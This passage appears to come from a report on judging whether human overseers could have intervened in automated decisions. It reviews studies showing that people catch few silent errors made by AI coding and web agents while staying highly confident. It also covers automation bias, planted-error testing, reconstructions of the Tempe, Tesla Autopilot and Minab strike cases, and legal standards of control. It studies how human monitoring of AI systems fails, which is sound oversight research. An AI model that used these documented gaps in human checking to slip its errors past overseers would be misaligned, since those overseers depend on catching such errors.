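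The airport's data contain no usable false-alarm rate. The system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those held harmless but prohibited items, such as a large bottle of water. The scores therefore can't distinguish a screener who is good at spotting threats from one who simply rejects more bags. Airports can solve this by inserting complete prepared images of bags, some with a threat and some without.

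Planted images can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload detected fewer planted images after only ten minutes, and the decline sped up as the shift went on. An agency that plants errors only at the start of a shift would miss this effect.

### How often people catch errors by AI systems

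Experiments on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, have found that people catch few of the agents' errors but are highly confident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in two. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

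Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at four or five out of five.

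Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. A log of this activity would have looked like diligent oversight in nine cases out of ten, but often people had only rerun the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In 40 cases they tested a risk that the task actually raised, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. In five cases they did not understand what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

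Results were similar for office tasks. In the second of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm judged answers from an agent that had searched the web. They spotted 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw its work as a flowchart, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each figure is based on about two dozen judgements, and the tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

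The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements and tried it on twelve other employees. They found errors faster, but their overall accuracy was 77 per cent, barely higher than the 73 per cent with the ordinary display. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. If a provider surveyed its users about this interface, they would report that oversight had improved.

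People may do no better when the AI's work is itself a check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers statements that a language model had written about what a piece of code should do. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct statements correctly but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Treating these results as a hit rate of 49 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 26 per cent gives a sensitivity of about 0.6, well below that of any of the agency's three reviewers. Plain-English explanations did not help overall.

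### Automation bias

Possible causes of such misses include lack of skill, lack of time and automation bias. Automation bias can lead an overseer to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

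An assessor can measure automation bias separately by asking people for their own judgement before showing them the system's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes such a test with pathology experts, who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, an expert gave up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. In 29 others, the advice corrected an expert's mistake. The wrong advice was more persuasive than the 7 per cent figure suggests, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

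People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook what a system fails to report, which is the danger for a duty manager whose screen shows no alerts.

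Article 14 of the AI Act includes a duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but a warning may only make them object more readily, to correct outputs as well as wrong ones. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* predicts that some providers will just issue a notice about the bias, and that stronger measures may lead overseers to discount good outputs. To test whether a warning or training course has helped, an assessor should compare overseers' sensitivity (how well they tell wrong outputs from correct ones) before and after it. The hit rate, the share of errors they catch, can rise simply because they object more often.

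### Objections to planted errors

People watch more closely when they think someone is testing them. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their first results. One said that failing a task made them suspect a trap. Practice probably explains some of the rise, but the suspicion would not last in an ordinary job. Participants fixed half of the defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. That second group had only six people.

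The agency can reduce this effect by planting errors all year, so that being tested becomes part of the job. Its hit rate then describes reviewers who expect planted errors, so the agency can no longer rely on the result if it stops planting them once the auditor has left.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a third of planted airport images looked unrealistic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most oversight experiments for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Records of real work, however, can be hard to interpret. In three live experiments reported in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected between 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents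 caught many errors before the person had to, so this figure is not the person's hit rate. The agency's best option is to model planted errors on real past cases and have a second reviewer re-examine a sample of real decisions to see whether planted and natural errors are missed equally often.

People are more likely to miss errors they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Planting errors makes them more common, so it improves the performance it is meant to measure. Airports do it partly for that reason, but the score will overstate normal performance if natural errors are much rarer than planted ones. The agency's reviewer checks 80 files a day. If 3 per cent of them contain planted errors, she will see 50 in about 21 working days. At a more realistic 0.5 per cent, it would take 125. An agency that needs an answer sooner can use the higher rate, provided it reports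 that rate next to the score.

The most serious objection to planting errors in live decisions is that it can harm people. If the agency altered a real claimant's file and the reviewer missed the change, the test would leave that person unpaid. Invented claimants remove this danger as long as their files cannot reach the bank, but they still take up the reviewer's time. Checking 50 files at six minutes each takes five hours, during which 50 real claimants wait. Airport screeners may also relax once they learn that the machine has planted nothing in a bag, and Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for that reason. When testing the duty manager, whose control stops everybody's payments, the agency should plant errors only in practice runs.

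## Reconstructing a past event

Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of planted errors may still have had no chance of catching the one that left a particular claimant unpaid. To judge whether a human could have intervened on one occasion, an assessor has to reconstruct that occasion. The work goes best in this order:

1. Fix the moment when the harm became unavoidable.
2. Fix the first sign that a person in the overseer's position could have noticed.
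3. Establish what the overseer could see and hear between those moments, and which controls worked.
4. Choose a reference human, the person whose abilities the assessor will assume.
5. Simulate what that person would have done and what would have followed.

Working backwards from the harm keeps the assessor from counting signs that came too late to act on. It also starts from the point that depends least on anyone's memory. In the benefits agency case, the bank can confirm that the payment file arrived at six o'clock, whatever the duty manager remembers.

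### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver at the wheel was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

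| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| about 6 | Test driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Software classes her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 3.9 | Car leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Software switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
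| 2.6 | Software classes her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back emergency braking |
| about 1 | Test driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Car sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Test driver turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph |

The software never classed the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's path. When it predicted a collision, it held back hard braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the test driver to act during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

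Braking tests on that road showed that the car could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds, so the NTSB put the deadline for full braking at about two seconds before impact. This is cautious, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot than one at constant speed. The car needed about 70 feet to stop, which it covered in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph, so a driver who was already braking hard 1.1 seconds before impact might just have stopped short. By either figure, the alert came too late to help, and so did the test driver's glance at the road, since she still had to react.

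The first noticeable sign was therefore the pedestrian herself. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then on a curve, where drivers do not usually scan beyond their own lane. The NTSB assumed that a person would have seen her 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight and she had just entered the next lane, where an attentive driver would normally look.

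It took more work to establish what a driver could have seen. NTSB investigators who went to the site at the hour of the crash found that visibility was considerably better than the video from the car's forward camera suggests. In the video, the woman appears only about two seconds before impact, as if she had come out of the dark. Four nights after the crash, police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle on the road, and a colleague in the Volvo reported seeing her from 637 feet away. The colleague was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so this distance is a maximum. The NTSB investigators also found that nothing blocked the line of sight during the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

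The test driver could have taken over at any time by braking, steering or accelerating, and the investigators found no mechanical fault. She told them she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contains no input from her at that time. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Video from the driver-facing camera shows her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

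The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. So a human who was watching could have intervened. But the NTSB doubted that Uber's arrangements would keep a driver attentive. People are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, yet Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely checked the video of its test drivers. The NTSB named the test driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors.

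### Tesla crashes with the hazard in view

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined whether drivers could have intervened before hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant driver supervision. An early batch of sixteen crashes involved emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In those with video, NHTSA found that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before impact.

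NHTSA upgraded that inquiry in June 2022 to a larger one, EA22002, and published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Its staff reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. Staff analysed 143 of the 211 in detail, and for 109 they had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

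| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In a group of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's test of engagement, so NHTSA concluded that the test was too weak. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all models fitted with Autopilot.

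The counts are strong evidence that many drivers had time to intervene. They do not show how often Autopilot drivers fail to intervene, because NHTSA counted only crashes, not the cases where a driver braked in time to avoid one. A driver may also see a hazard before noticing any sign that the car will not respond to it. At 70 mph, a fire engine ten seconds ahead is about 1,000 feet away. A driver whose car has always slowed for traffic may see the fire engine and reasonably expect the car to slow again, so the first sign of trouble is the car's later failure to brake. A careful driver would act before then, but an assessor should state which sign they used as the start of the driver's available time.

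NHTSA closed EA22002 in April 2024, then opened a recall query to examine whether Tesla's software update had dealt with the problem. In August 2025 it began a separate investigation into crash reports that Tesla had submitted months late, according to InsideEVs' *Feds Probe Tesla For Alleged Delay In Reporting Autopilot Crashes*.

### Average, competent or ideal

NHTSA and the NTSB both assumed an attentive driver, but attentive drivers react at different speeds. An ideal driver notices the hazard at once and brakes perfectly. If even that driver would have crashed, nobody could have prevented the collision, and the inquiry can stop. A competent driver meets the standard required by law or by the job. An average driver behaves as most people would in the same seat, and may get bored.

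The right comparison depends on who is asking. An employer who wants to know whether a test driver did her job should compare her with a competent driver, while a regulator who wants to know whether human supervision is a working safeguard should look at how the people who actually supervise perform. NHTSA took the regulator's view during the Tesla inquiry, stating that a driver's misuse of a system does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable (*NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Autopilot*, IoT World Today, 2022).

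The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines a competent driver numerically. It has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations records list 57 parties. It governs cars that keep their lane and speed by themselves on motorways, at up to 130 km/h. These cars must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Whether a collision counts as preventable depends on a simulation of a "competent and careful human driver", and the regulation offers two models for this.

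When a car cuts in from the next lane, the driver in the simpler model perceives the danger once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to a deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared, roughly three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. The other model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes earlier and more gently.

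*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that had filmed volunteers' everyday driving. Every driver had avoided a collision, but 24 of the 38 events would have ended in one if the driver had not reacted. The simpler model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, and it crashed in three. The other model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, sometimes by more than two seconds.

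A sample of near-crashes makes drivers look more capable than they are, because it leaves out drivers who crashed. That probably matters little here, because only three of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the simpler model is less competent than it should be and the other is too careful. An assessor who reconstructs an accident with the simpler model could call a crash unpreventable when ordinary drivers had avoided others like it. With the other model, the assessor might blame a driver for not braking at a wobble that most competent drivers would ignore.

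The Tempe figures show how much depends on reaction time. The regulation's models do not cover pedestrians, but an assessor can borrow the simpler one's reaction time and braking force. In this rough calculation the driver notices the woman as the car leaves the curve, at just under 45 mph:

| Time from noticing her to starting to brake | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.15 seconds (UN model) | Car stops about 60 feet short |
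| 2 seconds | Car stops about 6 feet short |
| 2.5 seconds | Car hits her at about 25 mph |

The choice of reference human matters more at higher speeds. At 70 mph, a driver with the UN model's reaction time has to notice a stationary obstacle about 3.5 seconds ahead to stop before it. NHTSA groups together the 42 crashes in which the hazard was visible for two to five seconds, so its table cannot show how many of them such a driver could have prevented by braking. Because the choice can determine the verdict, an assessor should make it before running the simulation and report how the result changes with a slower reference human.

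### A decision delay in the simulator

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. The crew had no automated decision to override, but the case is useful because investigators tested whether they could have flown back to an airport instead.

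The NTSB used an Airbus simulator in Toulouse to reproduce the wind, weight, speed and height of US Airways Flight 1549 as closely as it could. Pilots landed safely in eight of the 15 usable runs in which they turned back towards a runway immediately after the engines failed. These pilots knew what was going to happen, and the NTSB pointed out that an immediate turn left out the time a crew needs to recognise a bird strike and decide what to do. It therefore added a run with a 35-second delay before the turn, which failed to reach a runway.

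One failed run is weak evidence of how often crews would fail after such a delay, especially since pilots who turned at once also failed in seven of 15 runs. But an aircraft without engine power cannot regain the height it loses during the delay, so the delay must make failure more likely. Sullenberger also had to decide without knowing the odds. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short.

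CBS News ran the headline "NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia" over a story that also explained that landing in the river was the better choice. The headline is true of a pilot who knows in advance that the engines will fail and turns back the moment they do. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB concluded that ditching gave the highest probability of survival.

The same correction applies to the agency's duty manager. An assessor who gives a colleague the night's alarm and asks her to stop the run has to add the minutes the real manager needed to rule out a false alarm. The assessor should take this figure from drills in which managers did not know what was wrong, rather than estimate it after learning how the night ended.

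### Hindsight

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of little-known events and told some of them how each had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told it did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. An assessor always knows how the event ended, so she will tend to find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time.

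The bias distorts a reconstruction most at the second step, when the assessor identifies the first sign. Suppose the benefits agency's alarm sounded at two o'clock on the night of the duplicated wage file. In hindsight, the alarm obviously meant that the run was faulty. But if it had also sounded on thirty other nights that year when nothing was wrong, the manager had much less reason to suspect a fault. The assessor should count those nights before deciding that she should have acted on the alarm.

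Reviewers who do not know the outcome give a fairer answer. For a road crash, an assessor can cut the film before the impact and ask several drivers to press a pedal when they would brake. The assessor should mix in film of uneventful driving, because people who know that every clip ends in a crash will press early. At the agency, several reviewers could each get fifty files, including the disputed suspension, without knowing that any of them had led to a complaint. If nine out of ten reverse the suspension, the original reviewer could very probably have seen the problem, but if only two do, it is unsurprising that she missed it.

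Hindsight can also bias judgments in the overseer's favour. People who have watched the dark video from Tempe find it hard to believe that anyone could have seen the pedestrian, so the investigators' visit to the site at night was worthwhile.

### When records are missing

Investigators in Tempe had unusually good data, most of it from Uber. They checked the car's movements against Volvo's recorders and the test driver's account against records from outside companies. In the Tesla inquiry, NHTSA could not measure how long the hazard was visible for 34 of the 143 frontal crashes it studied closely. Tesla learns of a crash mainly when an airbag or similar device fires, and only if the car has a phone signal and an intact antenna. NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police report.

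UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder in every car it covers. The recorder must log each time the system switches on or off, each time it suppresses the driver's input, which control the driver used to override it, each request that the driver take over and the reason for it, and any detected collision. Each entry includes the date, the time and a way to identify the software version. These records settle whether the driver or the system was in control, which is often the main dispute.

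The record shows much less about whether the driver could have intervened. Its time stamps may be wrong by a second either way. In Tempe, the prediction of a collision, the alert and the impact all happened within 1.2 seconds. The regulation requires the record to show the order of events that share a time stamp, but with time stamps this coarse it could not show how many tenths of a second separated them. The car must also detect whether the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of her gaze, but the list of events to record does not include where she was looking.

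The newer *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN body that manages vehicle rules, goes further and recommends continuous data on the vehicle's movements and sensors around events such as collisions. Governments endorsed it in June 2025, and a UNECE working group has since reported that it was transferred into a broader regulation on automated driving systems.

The length of the record before a crash also matters. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineers' association, advises keeping five seconds of data before a crash and states that no facts show that a longer record would change any analysis. That claim is hard to accept, because five seconds would have missed the first radar detection in Tempe and the start of the test driver's last long look down. It would also have cut short the record in all 59 Tesla crashes in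 which the hazard was visible for five seconds or more.

When a fact is missing, the assessor can run the simulation for every plausible value. Volvo did this after the Tempe crash to find out whether the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have helped. Because the woman's walking speed and angle were uncertain, Volvo simulated 20 variations. The brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The uncertainty about her movements therefore hardly affected the answer, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo was assessing its own brakes.

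Sometimes a missing record changes the answer. Suppose the agency has lost the record of when its missing-payments alert reached the duty manager's phone, and can establish only that it arrived between ten and four minutes before the file left. A typical team needs eight minutes to stop the file. The manager could have stopped it if the alert came early in that interval but not if it came late, so the finding should be that the evidence is inconclusive.

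### The Minab school strike

Missing records are the main obstacle to reconstructing a far more serious case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which includes AI and reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

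Accounts of the human part in the strike come from people with different knowledge and interests. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

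Amodei's statement describes how the system is meant to work. He does not know what happened in this case, so his statement is not evidence that the person who approved the strike could have recognised a school. Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work as designed on old data. If the officials are right that somebody ignored a warning, the question is whether that warning reached a person who could still cancel the strike. If the only fault was an old image with no date on it, the approving officer may have had no sign that anything was wrong.

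The pace of the campaign does not settle the matter either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work in parallel, and staff may have prepared some targets weeks earlier. To apply the method to Minab, an investigator would need these records:

- the time of weapon release and the last moment at which anyone could have diverted or aborted the strike;
- the target file, with the date of each image and any entry that identified the building as a school;
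- each warning, with the time it was sent, who received it and what that person did;
- what the approving officer's screen showed, including any recommendation from the software and any output from Claude;
- how long the officer had the file open, how many others he or she approved that day, and whether he or she could refuse a target without a superior's consent.

With the file and the screen, the investigator could also run a blind test. Trained officers would each review a batch of real target files from that day, at the speed the original officer had to keep. The batch would include the Minab file, but the officers would not be told what happened there. The share who rejected that file would be the best available evidence of whether a competent person in the same position could have stopped the strike.

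## Who has to prove it, and how firmly

When the evidence is inconclusive, an assessor needs a rule for which side loses. If nobody can establish when the alert reached the benefits agency's duty manager, either the agency or the manager has to bear the consequences. Which one depends partly on why the agency says she could have intervened.

### Two reasons to make the claim

An operator may want to escape the rules on automated decisions. This gave Uber a reason to insist that its review team, not its software, had removed the drivers. The benefits agency could make the same claim about its reviewer.

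The operator may also want to move blame onto the overseer. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest the controls often takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but here the technology's reputation is protected at the human's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error. One Associated Press story mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. The operators had the authority and the controls to keep the pumps running, but they had no accurate sign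 that they should.

Elish relies largely on press coverage and later accounts, which show where blame fell but not whether anyone planned it. She allows that it may happen by accident and accepts that the operators made the meltdown worse. The idea fits less well when the overseer had a real opportunity to intervene. The test driver in Tempe, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, had working brakes and could have seen the pedestrian. She deserved some blame, but prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, whose arrangements had made her inattention likely.

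The required evidence should arguably be the same whatever the operator's reason, because the five conditions and most of the records are the same. An operator should not be able to tell a regulator that a reviewer really makes the decisions and also tell a claimant's lawyer that the same reviewer has no power over them.

But the agency has to prove different things for the two claims. To escape the rules on automated decisions, it has to show what its reviewers normally do across thousands of cases. Showing that they could have opened every file is not enough, because if they never did, they left the decisions to the machine. To blame the duty manager, the agency has to show what she could have done on one particular night. Evidence that a manager could intervene on an average night is not enough, since she may have been on duty on the worst night of the year.

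The agency should therefore have to prove all five conditions in both situations, using a fair sample of cases for the regulator and a reconstruction of the night for the manager. The proof against the manager should be firmer because she may lose her job. The regulator has to check more actively, because the manager will dispute the agency's account if she can, but reviewers have little reason to deny that their work matters, and claimants cannot see that work.

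### What courts require of commanders

For decades, international criminal courts have had to decide whether someone had the power to prevent a harm. Under the law of command responsibility, a superior is guilty if he knew, or had reason to know, of his subordinates' crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The accused usually denies having had that power, whereas an operator has an incentive to claim it.

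The leading test comes from a case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. It requires a superior to have had effective control over the perpetrators, meaning the "material ability" to prevent or punish their crimes. The trial judges acquitted Zejnil Delalić because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards. The prosecution argued on appeal that influence should be enough, but the appeal judges rejected any influence short of effective control, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal. ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001) reports that they affirmed his acquittal on 20 February 2001.

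Under the judgments collected in IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, a page from the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, courts may presume that a superior with legal authority also had effective control, unless evidence suggests otherwise. In 2008 the appeal judges in the case of Enver Hadžihasanović, a Bosnian army commander, explained that this presumption does not shift the burden of proof. The prosecution must still prove control beyond reasonable doubt unless the accused concedes it. In another case, the judges found that a brigade commander lacked effective control over one of the brigade's officers, although he had legal authority over the whole brigade.

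Authority can also exist without a title. IRMCT's *Failure to prevent or punish* includes an appeal judgment from the tribunal for Rwanda, which held that courts must look beyond a superior's formal powers to their actual capacity to act. The judges agreed that a court "cannot demand the impossible". By the same reasoning, the agency's runbook supports assuming that the duty manager had authority, but evidence of how her team actually worked can overturn that assumption.

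### Indicators of control

In 2004, the appeal judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, treated the signs of effective control as more a matter of evidence than of law. They found that he lacked command responsibility for most of the charges and cut his sentence from 45 years to nine. Blaškić had ordered troops to respect humanitarian rules, but the judges held that issuing such orders did not by itself prove that he controlled the troops who received them. In later judgments, judges ask what kind of orders a superior could give and whether anybody followed them.

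Case Matrix Network, which compiles legal resources on international crimes, lists other evidence that courts can use:

- subordinate units acted on the suspect's orders;
- he was responsible for discipline, promotions and removals;
- he could impose disciplinary measures or propose a prosecution.

Using any of these powers leaves traces. The agency's equivalents would be stop commands that halted a run and reversals that management left in place. An instruction that staff "should challenge the system" resembles Blaškić's humanitarian orders, because it shows what management wanted, not what staff could do.

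Proof that some orders were obeyed may not be enough to show effective control. Case Matrix Network records that Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, had great influence and at times issued military orders, but the trial judges found that he lacked effective control. Similarly, a manager who once persuaded the supplier to stop a run did not necessarily have the power to make it do so.

A court also cannot prove control by elimination. Hadžihasanović's trial judges inferred that he controlled a detachment of foreign fighters partly because no other authority did. The appeal judges said the absence of another authority "in no way" implied that he controlled it. An operator makes the same mistake when it argues that the person on the rota must have been in charge of an automated system because somebody had to be.

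In 2015 the appeal judges in the case of Vujadin Popović and others held that a commander who cannot prevent most of the crimes must still prevent those he can. Similarly, a duty manager who is too late to stop the first wrong payments may still be responsible for later ones. The judges also held that several people may have effective control at once, so proof that the manager could have acted does not excuse her director.

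In the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, the trial judges required notice of a strong risk that his forces would unlawfully shell Dubrovnik's Old Town. The appeal judges held that information alarming enough to justify further inquiry was sufficient. An unclear alert may therefore count as a noticeable sign if a competent overseer would have investigated it, provided there was time to do so.

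### The Bemba acquittal

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement that sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002, where they murdered, raped and pillaged. Bemba mostly stayed in Congo. In 2016 trial judges at the International Criminal Court convicted him as the troops' commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He had set up an inquiry and put a few soldiers on trial, but the judges considered these measures inadequate.

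In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had made serious errors in deciding that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate crimes in a foreign country, or his claim that he had written to its government. The majority also held that a court must identify what the commander should have done in the circumstances. Listing measures that he might in theory have taken is not enough, partly because an accused person can hardly disprove such a list.

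The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They thought the trial judges had enough evidence that Bemba could have done more, and that the majority should have deferred more to the trial judges' findings because they had heard the evidence. Other critics feared that commanders would escape liability by staying far from their troops. Defenders of the judgment replied that the majority had treated distance as one relevant fact, not as an excuse. The acquittal was based on the measures Bemba took, so it is not a finding that he lacked effective control.

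The majority's demand for a specific measure is right for overseers too. A duty manager cannot rebut the claim that she "should have done something", but she can produce evidence about whether pressing the stop button at ten past two would have worked. The critics' worry also applies, because an operator could place overseers so far from a system that they can do very little, and then say that nobody could have intervened. An assessor should accept that defence from the overseers but hold the operator responsible for the arrangement.

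### How sure the assessor has to be

Criminal courts demand more certainty than civil courts, and auditors have two levels of their own.

| Standard | Typical use | What the assessor must be able to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | No reasonable doubt remains |
| Balance of probabilities | Civil claims, especially in common-law countries | The claim is more likely true than not |
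| Reasonable assurance | Audits of annual accounts, Type 2 reports | The evidence is strong enough for a positive opinion |
| Limited assurance | Reviews of interim accounts | Nothing found suggests that the claim is false |

Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty, and the auditor states it as a positive opinion, such as that the controls operated effectively. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports that nothing came to her attention to suggest a problem. That wording does not suit a stop control that nobody has used, because the auditor has no results in which a problem could show up.

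These standards measure how sure the assessor is, which is separate from how reliable the overseers are. An assessor could be certain beyond reasonable doubt that the agency's managers stop only half of all faulty runs. A report on oversight therefore needs to give both the overseers' success rate and the assessor's confidence in that rate.

Combining the five conditions weakens the proof more than people expect. If the agency shows that each condition was 80 per cent likely to hold on the night of the fault, and the conditions are independent, the probability that all five held is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The manager therefore probably could not have intervened, even though each condition probably held. For the whole claim to be more likely than not, each condition would have to be more than 87 per cent likely, if all were equally likely. In practice the conditions are rarely independent,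 because a well-run agency tends to have both good alarms and good buttons, and this raises the combined probability. But an assessor who checks each condition separately on the balance of probabilities can still reach the wrong answer.

### Rules that put the burden on companies

In civil courts, whoever asserts something must usually prove it. Under EU data protection law, the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Zwenne (2023) contrasts this duty with the ordinary Dutch rule in his lecture slides, *Webinar Basiscursus AVG & UAVG*. He cites a March 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam District Court required Facebook's Irish company to prove that it had informed its users properly. The court noted that the relevant facts lay mainly within the company's domain.

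The burden did not move entirely. The foundation suing Facebook also claimed that two other companies in the group were jointly responsible, but it lost that point because its allegations were too general. For the benefits agency, this suggests that a claimant has to identify the decision she is challenging. The agency then has to show that a person took a real part in it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate.

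If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

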